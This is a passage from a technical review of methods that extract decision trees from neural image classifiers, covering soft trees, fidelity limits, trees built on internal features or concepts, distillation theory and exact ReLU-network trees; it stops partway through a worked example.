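### Frosst and Hinton's soft tree

Frosst and Hinton applied the approach to images, with a tree that they could train by gradient descent, like a network. Each internal node i has a filter wᵢ, with one weight per pixel, and a constant bᵢ. For an image x, the probability of taking the right branch is

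pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x·wᵢ + bᵢ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The filter covers the whole image instead of sliding across it like a convolutional filter. A larger β pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1.

Each leaf ℓ holds a fixed probability Q_k^ℓ for every class k, which the softmax function computes from learned parameters. The image affects only the probability of reaching each leaf, P^ℓ(x), which is the product of the branching probabilities along the path. If an image goes right at the root with probability 0.9 and right again at the next node with probability 0.8, it reaches the leaf below that node with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

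Training minimises the cross-entropy between each leaf's probabilities and the target probabilities T, weighted by the chance of reaching the leaf:

L(x) = −Σ_ℓ P^ℓ(x) Σ_k T_k log Q_k^ℓ.

This formula follows Frosst and Hinton's description in words. Their printed equation has an extra logarithm around the sum over leaves, which cannot be right because that sum is never positive. The loss is lower when each leaf fits the images likely to reach it and when the nodes above send images to leaves that fit them. For distillation, T combines the network's probabilities with the true labels, so the tree is trained both to imitate the network and to predict the correct labels.

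Without a further term, training tended to get stuck. Some nodes sent almost every image the same way, and at such extreme probabilities the gradient is too small to change them. Frosst and Hinton therefore added a balance penalty. Let αᵢ be the average probability of going right at node i, with each image weighted by its probability of reaching the node. The penalty is

C = −λ Σᵢ [½ log αᵢ + ½ log(1 − αᵢ)],

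where λ sets its strength. A node that splits its images evenly adds 0.69λ, and one that splits them 99 to 1 adds 2.31λ. The strength halves with each level of depth, because a node near the bottom may need to separate two classes of unequal size.

Frosst and Hinton use only the trained tree's most probable leaf to make a prediction, so the filters on the path to that leaf, and the direction taken at each, explain the prediction. Averaging the predictions of all the leaves, weighted by their probabilities, is slightly more accurate, but then every filter in the tree contributes to every prediction.

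On MNIST, distillation raised the accuracy of the depth-8 soft trees discussed above from 94.45% to 96.76%, about halfway to the convolutional network's 99.21%. Frosst and Hinton do not report fidelity, so it is known only to lie within the narrow range worked out above. On a dataset of numerical descriptions of printed letters, the distilled tree reached 81.0% accuracy and its teacher, a group of networks, reached 95.9%, so the two agreed on at most 85.1% of inputs.

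Some filters are easy to interpret. In a smaller tree of depth 4, one node near the bottom separates 3s from 8s, and its filter responds to the two areas where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. But explaining one prediction of the depth-8 tree requires eight filters with 784 weights each, which are readable only if they form recognisable pictures. *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* (2024), which trained similar soft trees on MNIST, found no specific shapes in the filters near the root, only a vague emphasis on a ring-shaped area.

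Frosst and Hinton write that their soft tree mimics the network's function but "works in a completely different way". This describes the soft tree better than the view of Bastani and colleagues, who hold that a tree that approximates a model well mirrors its computation. The network builds each layer's features from the previous layer's, while every test in the tree reads the pixels directly.

### Three causes of fidelity loss

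If a surrogate tree disagrees with its network on a fifth of all inputs, the tree may be unable to express the network's function, the network may have labelled too few training inputs, or training may have missed a better tree of the same size. Only the first of these would indicate how complex the network's decisions are.

A tree's limits come from the form of its tests as well as its size. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (Suh and Jha, 2026) makes this distinction for distilled trees and other restricted student models. For example, a tree that can test weighted sums needs only one node for the rule "feature 1 is greater than feature 2", while a tree that compares one feature at a time with a threshold can only approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase of many small steps.

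The type of tree can greatly affect accuracy. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026), an ordinary tree was about 57% accurate on a classification task, a soft tree with 63 internal nodes about 90% and a network about 98%. According to the paper, however, the soft tree offers little or no interpretability. Adding more simple tests to a tree also makes it harder to interpret. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), trees that imitate control networks have about 1,800 internal nodes at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20. Trees of this size are too large for a person to keep in mind, although a computer can check them.

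Too few queries can affect which tests a tree contains as well as its fidelity. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, estimate the probability p that a fresh set of generated inputs would favour a rival test at a node. If n inputs give a probability p, reducing it to a target α takes about

n′ = n (z_α / z_p)²

inputs, where z_p is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. If 1,000 inputs leave a 25% chance of a different choice, reducing this to 5% takes about 6,000. When two tests are almost equally good, the number becomes enormous. Zhou and colleagues warn that many published trees may therefore reflect the particular inputs that someone happened to generate more than the model they are meant to explain.

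Bastani and colleagues' results support this concern. They repeatedly extracted trees from a random forest that predicts diabetes risk and compared the tests at corresponding nodes. On average, two trees shared 52% of their tests when the extraction used 2,000 samples per node and 67% when it used 20,000.

What the network returns for each query matters too. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained student networks on a tenth of the CIFAR-100 photographs. Students reached 35.4% accuracy when trained on the true labels and 60.8% when trained on a teacher's probabilities. With all the photographs, the advantage shrank to about two percentage points. These figures measure accuracy rather than fidelity, but they suggest recording probabilities can partly make up for a shortage of queries.

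In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) used less informative labels. They labelled each state of a simulated power grid with actions drawn at random from the network's probabilities, so the labels for a single state could contradict one another. A tree with 100 leaves agreed with the network's top choice in 78.3% of test states, while a random forest with about 190,000 nodes agreed in only 63.3%. They suggest this was probably because the forest averaged over the contradictory labels.

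Stanton and colleagues provide the best evidence about imperfect training, although their students were networks, not trees. They first distilled LeNet-5, a small network trained on 200 MNIST digits, into a student with the same architecture. With enough additional digits, the student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images. When they tried the same approach with a 56-layer network on CIFAR-100, agreement stayed below 80% even after they added 50,000 artificial images to the training set.

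The student had the same design as its teacher, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the shortfall. More varied training images helped only slightly, and they made the training task harder. With the most heavily altered images, the student matched its teacher on only about 60% of its training images. In the 20-layer experiment described earlier, agreement depended sharply on the student's starting weights. Students that started with a mixture of 25% teacher weights and 75% random weights settled on a poor solution, but with 37.5% teacher weights, agreement with the teacher rose to nearly 100%.

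TREPAN and CART never revise a test once they have chosen it, so a poor choice near the root affects everything below. Soft trees can revise their tests, but this makes training unstable. According to *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025), changes in the upper nodes can greatly alter what the lower nodes do. In that paper's experiments, trees built step by step came closer to the teacher's performance than trees of the same size trained all at once, given enough nodes.

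The soft trees in *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* averaged 98.27% accuracy on MNIST at depth 8 without a teacher, so the gap between Frosst and Hinton's tree and their network does not show that a tree of that depth is too small for the task. The leaves of these soft trees compute weighted sums of the pixels instead of holding fixed probabilities, so it is unclear how much of the improvement over Frosst and Hinton's tree came from better training and how much from the more flexible leaves.

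A researcher can partly separate the causes of a tree's disagreement with the network. If the tree matches the network on the inputs it learned from but not on new ones, it probably needs more queries. If it fails on both, either no tree of that shape can match the network or the training failed to find one that does. To find out which, the researcher could train a second tree of the same shape to copy the first. A perfect copy exists, so any disagreement between the two trees on the training inputs must come from the training.

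### Why tests on pixels fail on photographs

*Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* compares three kinds of tree on four image datasets. The first, CART, tests one pixel at a time, the second tests weighted sums of all the pixels, and the third applies a small convolutional layer at each node. All three learned from true labels.

| Images | One pixel per test | Weighted sum of pixels | Convolution at each node |
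|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 86.00% | 98.61% | 98.87% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 79.97% | 90.55% | 92.21% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 30.46% | 53.29% | 68.64% |
| Celebrity faces, male or female | 85.18% | 95.67% | 97.00% |

The trees do far worse on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, although both datasets have ten classes and CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels high and wide. Greater depth helps little. For trees that test weighted sums, increasing the number of leaves from 16 to 1,024 raised the average accuracy from 47.18% to 52.79%.

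The main difficulty is that a test on pixels refers to fixed positions. A 5-by-5-pixel pattern can appear at 784 positions in a CIFAR-10 image. A convolutional layer can detect it at any of them with a single filter of 75 weights, whereas a tree on pixels has to learn each position separately. MNIST digits are centred, and the celebrity photographs show faces in roughly the same place, so a given pixel tends to have the same meaning across images. In CIFAR-10, a dog's head can be anywhere, and the same pixel may show fur in one photograph and grass in another. Changes in lighting also make it less reliable to compare a single pixel with a fixed threshold.

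Low accuracy also limits fidelity. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, report that ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, reaches 94.97% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A tree with 53.29% accuracy can agree with that network on at most 58.3% of images. Distillation might produce a better tree, but on MNIST it raised accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points.

Larger images also make the tests unwieldy. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so a soft tree of depth 8 would need about 38 million weights for its 255 filters, more than a quarter of the number in VGG-16.

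Generating useful queries is also harder. If TREPAN drew every pixel separately, the result would look like random noise. A draw from Bastani and colleagues' mixture would look like a blurry average image with noise on top. The network's labels for such images might have little to do with how it classifies photographs. When Stanton and colleagues added noise to their training images, their students agreed less with the teacher.

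Wan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that Frosst and Hinton's soft tree and similar methods at the time perform poorly on standard image classification. More recent distillation into trees has mostly been applied to control systems, such as the power grid and heat pumps above, and to tabular data. *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026), which distils large models for tabular data into trees, describes tree students as less studied than neural ones. *Convolutional Model Trees* (2025) proposes trees designed for images but calls itself an "ideas" paper.

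The closest recent results on photographs come from methods that test a network's internal features, after its earlier layers have already found many of the patterns. *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) explains a vision transformer's decisions about one class at a time, using a short list of points instead of a tree. An image earns points for each type of region, such as a row of bus windows, that covers enough of it, and counts as a member of the class if its total is high enough. Over twenty ImageNet classes, the lists matched the transformer's decisions 98.4% of the time, weighting images inside and outside the class equally. However, most of the outside images were easy to reject. When the outside images came only from the five classes that the transformer treats as most similar, agreement fell to 67% for beagles and 85% for school buses.

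## Decision trees built on a network's internal features

A decision tree classifies photographs much more accurately when its inputs are a trained network's activations instead of pixels. Wan and colleagues fitted an ordinary tree to the features that ResNet-18 passes to its last layer. It classified 93.97% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, one percentage point less than the network and about 41 points more than the trees that test weighted sums of pixels. With more classes, the gap between the tree and the network widened, and trees that test weighted sums of the features were far less accurate.

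| Images | Classes | Network | Tree, one feature per test | Tree, weighted sums of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.97% | 93.97% | 94.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75.92% | 64.45% | 38.67% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 64.13% | 52.09% | 15.63% |

Wan and colleagues blame overfitting, since the tests in both kinds of tree are chosen using the training data. The good result on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on which layer supplies the tree's features. ResNet-18 computes only one weighted sum of these features per class to classify an image, so the earlier layers have already largely separated the classes. A tree can explain only the computation that follows the features it uses, which in this case is a single layer.

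### How single predictions become a tree

*Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* presents the most elaborate tree of this type. Zhang and colleagues wanted to show which parts of an animal a network relied on for each prediction, and how much each part added to the score. Each tree covers one category, such as birds, which the network has to distinguish from random other pictures.

The method first needs filters that a person can name. Filters in high layers often respond to several unrelated things, so training adds a penalty for each filter f in the top convolutional layer:

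Loss_f = −MI(X_f; P).

X_f stands for the filter's feature maps on the training images. P stands for the possible locations of an object part, which are the L × L positions on the map plus one option for a missing part. MI is mutual information, a measure of how strongly two quantities depend on each other. The penalty is low if the filter has a single peak where the part is and stays inactive when the part is missing. It discourages patterns that repeat all over the map, which are more likely to be textures than parts. Nobody labels the parts in advance, so training determines which region of the animal each filter responds to.

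On any one image, the set of ReLUs that output zero is fixed, so the fully connected layers above these filters amount to one linear formula,

y = Σ g_hwd x_hwd + b,

where y is the category's score before the softmax, x_hwd is the activation of filter d at position (h, w), and g_hwd is the gradient of y with respect to that activation. To get one number per filter, Zhang and colleagues add up the filter's activations over all positions and average its gradients, with some rescaling. This gives

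y ≈ g·x + b.

The second formula is approximate because it multiplies a filter's activation by the average gradient over the whole map rather than the gradient at the peak. The product g_d x_d is the contribution of filter d. For example, if g = (0.8, 0.6) and x = (5, 2), the first filter contributes 4 and the second contributes 1.2.

Another picture activates other ReLUs and so has a different g. Every training picture of the category therefore starts as a leaf of its own, with its own g and b, and all the leaves hang directly from the root. The algorithm then merges nodes in pairs. Each merged node holds one formula for all the pictures below it, which the paper calls a decision mode:

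h(x) = w·x + b, with w = α ∘ ḡ.

Here ḡ is the average direction of the pictures' gradients, α is a mask with a 0 or 1 for each filter, and ∘ means multiplication entry by entry. The algorithm chooses α and b to minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ + b − yᵢ)² + λ Σ_d α_d

over the node's n pictures. A filter stays in the formula only if it lowers the average squared error by more than λ.

To decide which nodes to merge, the algorithm needs a measure of how well the tree recognises the category. Let ĥ(x) be the score that image x receives from the root's best-matching child. The likelihood of image i is

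P(xᵢ) = exp(γĥ(xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(γĥ(xⱼ)),

where γ is a constant and the sum runs over all training images, with and without the animal. The algorithm tries to increase

Σᵢ log P(xᵢ) − β|V|,

where the sum covers only pictures of the category and |V| is the number of children the root has. The experiments use β = 1. Merging two nodes removes one child, which gains 1, so a merge pays off if it lowers the total log-likelihood by less than 1. The algorithm always makes the merge with the largest gain per picture involved, and stops when no merge gains anything.

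To explain a new picture, a researcher computes its gradient vector g from the network and moves down the tree from the root, each time choosing the child whose w is closest in direction to g. Nodes near the root give general explanations, and lower nodes give more specific ones. The researcher also assigns every filter to a named body part, by hand or by the nearest labelled landmark, and adds up the filters' contributions for each part.

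### Why the leaves match perfectly and classify worst

Zhang and colleagues tested each level of the tree by removing everything above it and attaching its nodes directly to the root. These are the averages for VGG-16 networks on 30 animal categories from the ILSVRC Animal-Part dataset:

| Level of the tree | Nodes | Accuracy | Match of filter contributions | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
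| Network itself | – | 96.7% | – | – |
| 2nd | 4.8 | 94.4% | 0.23 | 0.052 |
| 5th | 31.6 | 89.0% | 0.30 | 0.064 |
| 10th | 69.1 | 88.7% | 0.36 | 0.063 |
| 50th | 236.5 | 88.6% | 0.52 | 0.049 |
| 100th | 402.1 | 88.7% | 0.65 | 0.034 |
| Leaves | one per picture | 87.8% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The match compares each filter's contribution according to the tree, w_d x_d, with its contribution according to the network's gradient, g_d x_d. It divides the smaller by the larger, so a filter that contributes 4 in the network and 3 in the tree scores 0.75, and a filter the node leaves out scores 0. The match is low near the root partly by design, because the nodes there drop weak filters and use one formula for many pictures.

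The method matches each training picture of the category to its own leaf, since no other direction can be more similar to the picture's g than g itself. At the leaves, it therefore compares a formula with itself, which guarantees the match of 1.00, just as the method guarantees the zero error discussed earlier. A new picture has no leaf of its own, so neither value measures how well the tree would explain a new prediction.

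Accuracy does not improve along with the match because it is also measured on pictures without the animal. A leaf's constant b is set so that the formula produces the right score for one picture of, say, a horse. A picture of a street must also end up at some leaf, where it is scored by a formula set for a horse. Pictures without the animal affect only the choice of merges, through the denominator of P(xᵢ), so merged nodes, unlike leaves, have been selected to some extent for telling the two groups apart. This probably explains why the tree is most accurate near the root. Accuracy falls by 5.4 points between the second level and the fifth, and by only 1.2 more from there to the leaves.

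The paper does not report fidelity, but the two accuracies limit how often the tree and the network can agree. At the leaves, they agree on at most 91.1% of the images, despite the perfect match and the zero error. At the second level, they agree on between 91.1% and 97.7%.

For one network, VGG-M, the tree was more accurate than the network it explains. The tree's second level reached 97.2% on CUB200, a collection of bird photographs in which all 200 species count as one category, and 95.7% on the VOC Part animals. The network reached 96.0% and 94.2%. Zhang and colleagues do not explain this. One possible reason is that a formula averaged over many birds, without the weakest filters, is less sensitive to oddities that mislead the network. Another is that the tree's scores happened to suit the cut-off between "bird" and "not bird" better. Neither would make the tree a better explanation,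 because on at least 1.2% of the CUB200 images the tree must be right where the network is wrong, and so fails to reproduce the decision it is supposed to explain.

The best evidence for the tree comes from a test in which Zhang and colleagues removed the activations of all filters assigned to one body part, measured how far the score fell, and compared the drop with the contribution the tree assigns to that part. On CUB200, the average difference was 0.013 of the typical score at the tree's second level and 0.009 at its hundredth. The largest was 0.028, for the breast. These differences are small, but the table does not show how large the contributions themselves were. The paper's formula also averages signed differences, so overestimates on some pictures could cancel underestimates on others.

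### A tree for an altered network

Zhang and colleagues changed the network considerably before explaining it, although they describe their method as explaining a pre-trained network. They applied the filter penalty to the top convolutional layer and added another layer of the same kind. They started the new layer and all the fully connected layers from scratch, then trained the network to recognise one category. Only the older convolutional layers began with the weights of the ImageNet network. Someone who wants to know why an existing 1,000-class classifier mistakes huskies for wolves would therefore get an explanation of a different classifier. The filter penalty also does not work with skip connections, which carry activations past some layers, so the method excludes ResNets.

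The tree also cannot classify a picture without the network. Choosing a branch requires the picture's gradient, and computing that gradient means running the network forwards, which already produces its answer, and then backwards. In practice, the tree organises the network's local formulas. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a tree reflects the network "more directly and strictly" than distilled trees do. This is partly fair, because the leaves come from the network's own derivatives, whereas Frosst and Hinton's soft tree learns only from the network's outputs. But a distilled tree makes its own predictions, which a researcher can check against the network's. Zhang and colleagues' tree receives much of the network's computation as input, so its agreement with the network is less informative.

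The tree does not explain anything below the top convolutional layers. It may attribute 2.32% of a score to a head filter, but it does not show how the network detected the head. The part names are also approximate because, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the penalty ties filters to parts only roughly, and a filter may respond to something else in difficult pictures. The tree is more than 100 levels deep, so a person could read only the few nodes near the root, where the match with the network's filter contributions is lowest. At the second level, the match ranged from 0.21 to 0.47 across all the networks and datasets in the paper.

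### Trees over named concepts

Another approach leaves the filters as they are and looks for familiar concepts in their combined activity. Chyung, Tsang and Liu (2019), in *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs*, used BRODEN, a collection of over 60,000 images labelled for objects, materials, colours and scenes. They ran these images through ResNet-50 and recorded the activations in one layer. For each of about 200 concepts, such as "wheel" or "sky", they trained a linear classifier on these activations, and discarded those less than 75% accurate. The third of the network's four main blocks worked best, with an average accuracy of 84.4%. Colours were the easiest to detect.

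The remaining classifiers turn an image into a list of yes-or-no answers, and an ordinary decision tree learns to predict the network's decision from this list. Chyung and colleagues tested this on a network whose last layer alone they had retrained to distinguish flowers, dogs, cars and people. A tree of depth 5 matched the network's decision on 91.34% of images, and deeper trees did hardly better. The depth-5 tree has easily readable rules, such as that a wheel indicates a car and an eyebrow without a wheel indicates a person.

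This method has an advantage over the filter penalty because it explains a network without altering its features. The tree replaces the fourth block and the last layer, but it does not explain the first three blocks or what each concept classifier responds to. A node labelled "wheel" tests the classifier's output, not whether a wheel is present. Chyung and colleagues trained the classifiers on equal numbers of images with and without the concept. Suppose a concept appears in 5% of ordinary images and its classifier is right 84% of the time on both groups. It then detects the concept correctly in 4.2% of all images and wrongly in 15.2%, so only about 22% of its detections are correct.

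A linear classifier also shows only that a layer contains information about wheels, which the later layers may not use. The tree can test only for concepts that BRODEN labels, and if the network recognises cars by their windscreens, a tree that tests for wheels will still agree with it on most pictures. With four classes as different as flowers and cars, many concepts could serve as substitutes in this way.

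*Visualizing Surrogate Decision Trees of Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Jia, Lin and colleagues, presents CNN2DT, which reverses the order of these steps. The tool cuts the network into a feature extractor and a classifier, fits a tree that tests single features from the extractor, and names the features afterwards. To name a feature, it compares the image regions where the feature is active with labelled regions such as eyes or muzzles. For each label, it divides the area that both regions cover by the area that at least one of them covers, and it chooses the label with the highest ratio. The best label can still fit poorly, and Jia and colleagues list features with several meanings, or none that people recognise, among the tool's limitations. One node in their slides, which receives 71 images (35 from one class and 24 from another), tests whether feature 28 is at most 46.5589. Naming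 the feature "muzzle" would make this test easier to read but would not explain the threshold.

For a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, the slides of Jia and colleagues list an accuracy of 89.5% and a fidelity of 75%, without stating which model the accuracy belongs to. It is almost certainly the network's, because if the tree were right on 89.5% of images and agreed with the network on only 75%, the network could be right on at most 85.5%, at least four points below the tree. If the figure is the network's, the tree's own accuracy lies between 64.5% and 85.5%. The tree doesn't explain the feature extractor, and it disagrees with the network on a quarter of the images even though it starts from the network's own features and has only ten classes to separate.

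### Trees that replace only the last layer

*Knowledge Distillation of Convolutional Neural Networks through Feature Map Transformation using Decision Trees* (Srinivas and Sheet, 2024) takes the tree's inputs from even later in the network. The networks classify small medical images and have five convolutional layers. A fully connected layer reduces the last feature maps from 1,024 numbers to four, which feed the softmax. The trees use only these four numbers as inputs and have five leaves each.

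| Dataset | Network | Tree | Accuracy cost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 78.5% | 68.1% | 10.4 |
| Retinal scans | 91.5% | 82.4% | 9.1 |
| Chest X-rays for pneumonia | 96.5% | 89.8% | 6.7 |

The table contradicts the abstract's claim that the trees are as good as the network. The result for retinal scans is especially poor. That dataset has four classes, so the four numbers appear to be the class scores, and the network's answer is the class with the largest score. Picking the largest score would reproduce the network perfectly and is easier to understand than any tree. The tree instead compares one score at a time with a fixed threshold, which is a bad way to find a maximum and loses 9.1 points. It also doesn't explain how the network arrived at the scores.

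Wan and colleagues reorganise the network's last layer as a tree, which they call a neural-backed decision tree. The last layer has a weight vector w_k for each class k, and scores the class by the product w_k·x, where x is the vector of features. The method repeatedly groups the classes with the most similar weight vectors until all of them form one tree, with a class at each leaf. Each inner node gets the average of the weight vectors below it. To classify an image, the method computes the product of x with each child's vector at each inner node and turns the results into probabilities with a softmax. It then multiplies the probabilities along each path and chooses the class with the most probable path.

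*Making decision trees accurate again* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020), an article for general readers by the same researchers, points out that a tree with every class attached directly to the root is identical to the ordinary last layer. The deeper tree adds comparisons between groups of classes. Because an inner node's vector is an average, its product with x is the average score of the classes below it. A node that separates animals from vehicles therefore compares the average animal score with the average vehicle score.

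This can change the prediction. Suppose the scores are 9 for dog, −3 for cat, 5 for car and 4 for ship. The network predicts "dog". The animal scores average 3 and the vehicle scores average 4.5, so the tree gives the vehicle branch a probability of 0.82. Dog gets a probability of 0.18 and car gets 0.60, so the tree predicts "car".

Wan and colleagues therefore retrain the network with an additional loss that rewards correct answers from the tree. After retraining, the tree built on ResNet-18 reached 77.09% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 75.92% for the original network and 64.45% for the ordinary tree on the original network's features. On ImageNet, a tree built on EfficientNet reached 76.60%, 0.63 percentage points below EfficientNet itself.

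These are good classifiers, but we can learn little about the original network from their accuracies. Both parts of the training loss compare predictions with the true labels, so neither keeps the new model close to the original. Retraining raises the network's accuracy by up to two points even when it runs with its normal last layer. The tree explains only the last layer of the retrained model. Wan and colleagues write that the design keeps "high-level interpretability while using neural networks for low-level decisions".

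The order of decisions in a printed explanation comes from the tree, not from the sequence of steps inside the network. "Animal, then carnivore, then cat" does not mean that the model first recognised an animal and then narrowed it down, because the root's comparison uses the same finished features as the comparison between cat and dog. Wan and colleagues name each node with the most specific term in WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns, that covers all the classes below it. They note that some groups probably rest on something WordNet has no term for, such as fish and boats both appearing in water.

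They tested the names on images of classes that the model had never seen. For example, a model trained on CIFAR-10 should send a turtle down the animal branch. The trees placed such images correctly 8 to 16 percentage points more often than the original networks did. This supports names like "animal" for the retrained model's nodes, but it doesn't show which visual features the nodes depend on.

### An integer scorecard for a vision transformer

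AtomEx, a recent method by Tredowicz and colleagues, explains a vision transformer with lists of points and leaves the original network unchanged. It first runs the transformer on 16 slightly shifted copies of an image and combines the results into a 56 by 56 grid of sites. Each site has a list of 768 numbers, taken just before the transformer's last attention step. AtomEx compares this list with 20 learned patterns and assigns the site to the closest one. It ignores sites assigned to ten of the patterns, and sites assigned to the other ten form groups such as window rows or wheels.

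To learn the patterns, Tredowicz and colleagues train a small intermediate network to reproduce the transformer's decision about one class. This network sees only the map of groups, so all the information it uses must be in the map. A penalty on long boundaries keeps the groups compact. They then freeze the patterns and replace the intermediate network with a scorecard, which accepts an image if

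Σ_k p_k · 1[a_k > m_k] ≥ T.

Here a_k is the share of the image that group k covers, m_k is the group's threshold, p_k is a whole number of points, and T is the total required. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. On the school-bus card, which requires 5 points, one bus scores 14 and an ambulance scores 2 for its wheels. Of the 60 cards for twenty randomly chosen classes, 58 use four to six groups.

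The balanced fidelity of 98.4% mentioned earlier was measured on the finished scorecards, but the figures for the most similar classes, 67% for beagles and 85% for school buses, were measured on the intermediate network. The scorecards' figures for these classes are lower, at 57.8% and 81.4%. Among images from the five classes most similar to beagles, such as basset hounds and foxhounds, the beagle card rejects only 16% of those the transformer rejects. It recognizes hounds in general but does little to distinguish beagles from other hounds.

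Tredowicz and colleagues also fitted decision trees with six splits to the same areas, which allows a direct comparison of the two forms of explanation. These are averages over the twenty random classes:

| Model | Balanced fidelity, mostly easy images | Balanced fidelity, five nearest classes | Nearest-class images correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate network | 98.9% | 82.1% | 65.3% |
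| Scorecard | 98.4% | 80.3% | 62.3% |
| Decision tree | 97.6% | 84.1% | 72.0% |

The tree is the least faithful model on easy images but the most faithful on hard ones. It can reject an image because some group is present, whereas the scorecard can only add points. The usual fidelity figure would favour the scorecard, even though the tree better reproduces hard distinctions.

Balanced fidelity can also be high when most acceptances are wrong. Tredowicz and colleagues estimate that if one image in a thousand showed a beagle, the transformer would agree with only about 9% of the intermediate network's "beagle" answers. The rest would be false alarms on the other images, which are far more numerous.

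They call the scorecards "surrogate explanations, not verified causal accounts" of the transformer. Their experiments support this caution. When they replaced one of the class's groups with pixels from another image, the transformer's decision changed in 8.1% of cases for beagles and 6.5% for school buses. The card followed only 2.4% of these changes for beagles and 10.1% for school buses. The card also treats a piece of a school bus as evidence of a bus far more readily than the transformer does. Pasting such a piece into another picture changed the card's answer in 14.1% of cases and the transformer's in about 0.2%.

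A small user study tested whether people could apply the cards. Participants studied each card with six solved examples, then predicted the transformer's answers for new photographs. They were right 60.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On photographs where the card disagrees with the transformer, they were right only 30.0% of the time, because following the card misled them.

AtomEx explains only how the arrangement of groups relates to the decision, not how the transformer's earlier layers come to treat two patches of yellow metal as alike. It also replaces the last attention step with the scorecard. The groups depend on the type of network. They mostly behaved similarly in a second transformer of the same general design, but in Swin-B, which processes images in windows and merges patches as it goes, they did not reliably follow the object.

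### When access to the inside makes extraction easier

All these methods assume that a network's internal features help in finding a tree. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) proves that they can, under certain conditions. It treats extraction as a search for a tree g whose fidelity loss, the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the network f, is at most ε. The search may fail with probability at most δ. Unlike an algorithm that learns only from labelled examples, an extraction algorithm may also inspect the network itself.

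Even if a network with yes-or-no inputs behaves exactly like a decision tree, finding that tree is NP-hard for an algorithm that can only query the network, so no known method solves the problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

The theorem adds a condition on the network's activations. Let φ(x) be the list of all its activations on input x. Each path that starts at the root of the hidden tree corresponds to a combination of conditions, such as "x₃ is true and x₇ is false". For every such combination S, there must be a vector of weights w_S, no longer than a fixed limit τ, with

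w_S·φ(x) = 1 if all the conditions in S hold, and 0 otherwise,

for every input x. In other words, a weighted sum of activations must reveal how far along each path an input gets. Boix-Adserà calls this the linear representation hypothesis, and cites many experiments in which weighted sums of activations do reveal meaningful features.

Under this condition, he gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in d, s, 1/ε, the number of activations and 2^r. If all inputs are equally likely, the factor 2^r disappears. The algorithm uses linear probes to test whether some weighted sum of the activations reproduces a given combination of conditions, so it can build paths one condition at a time and extend only those that pass. With 100 variables, there are about 1.3 million combinations of three conditions. If only the true tree's paths pass the test, a search for a tree of depth 3 tries at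 most 1,380 combinations: 200 first conditions, 198 extensions for each of two branches, and 196 for each of the four branches below those.

Boix-Adserà also used the algorithm to recover trees from deep networks that he had trained to learn a decision tree. Image classifiers are a much less favourable case, because nobody knows whether any of them behaves like a small tree, and he notes that networks can learn functions for which no small tree exists. The theorem's trees also test the network's inputs directly. For photographs, these inputs would be pixels, so even a perfectly extracted tree would have the unreadable tests described in the previous section.

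The theorem suggests a stricter test for trees over concepts. Chyung and colleagues also use linear probes, but only for one concept at a time. If the network works through the steps of their tree, some layer might also represent the combinations of concepts along the tree's paths, such as "an eyebrow and no wheel", and linear probes could test for them. If the probes found none, the tree's intermediate steps would have no simple counterpart in the network's activations, however often the tree and the network agreed.

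## Decision trees that reproduce a network exactly

All the trees extracted from image classifiers so far disagree with the original network on some images. A network built from ReLU units also has a tree that gives the same output for every input, so the tree loses no accuracy or fidelity. A researcher can calculate this tree from the network's weights, without training the tree or generating any inputs.

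### Why a ReLU network is also a tree

A ReLU unit is active if its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Once we know which units are active, nothing nonlinear is left, as with the fully connected layers that Zhang and colleagues turned into linear formulas. A network with two hidden layers computes

y = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

where the W's are weights, the b's are constants, and D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. As long as D₁ and D₂ stay the same, y is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The softmax function can be ignored, because it never changes which class has the highest score.

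*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that the inputs that share a pattern of active units form a convex polytope, a region with flat faces and no dents. A first-layer unit is active when a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold, which is one linear inequality. Once the first layer's states are fixed, the input to a second-layer unit is also a weighted sum of the network's inputs, so its state adds another linear inequality, and the same applies to each later layer.

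Each node of the tree tests one of these inequalities to determine whether a unit is active, starting with the first layer. Each leaf holds the linear formula for the pattern of active units on its path. The same second-layer unit appears on many paths, with different weights on each, because its formula depends on which first-layer units are active. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that such a tree exists for every feedforward ReLU network. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) proves the same for fully connected networks with a single output.

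Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units that computes

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.5

and predicts class 1 when y is positive. Its tree has two levels of tests and four leaves:

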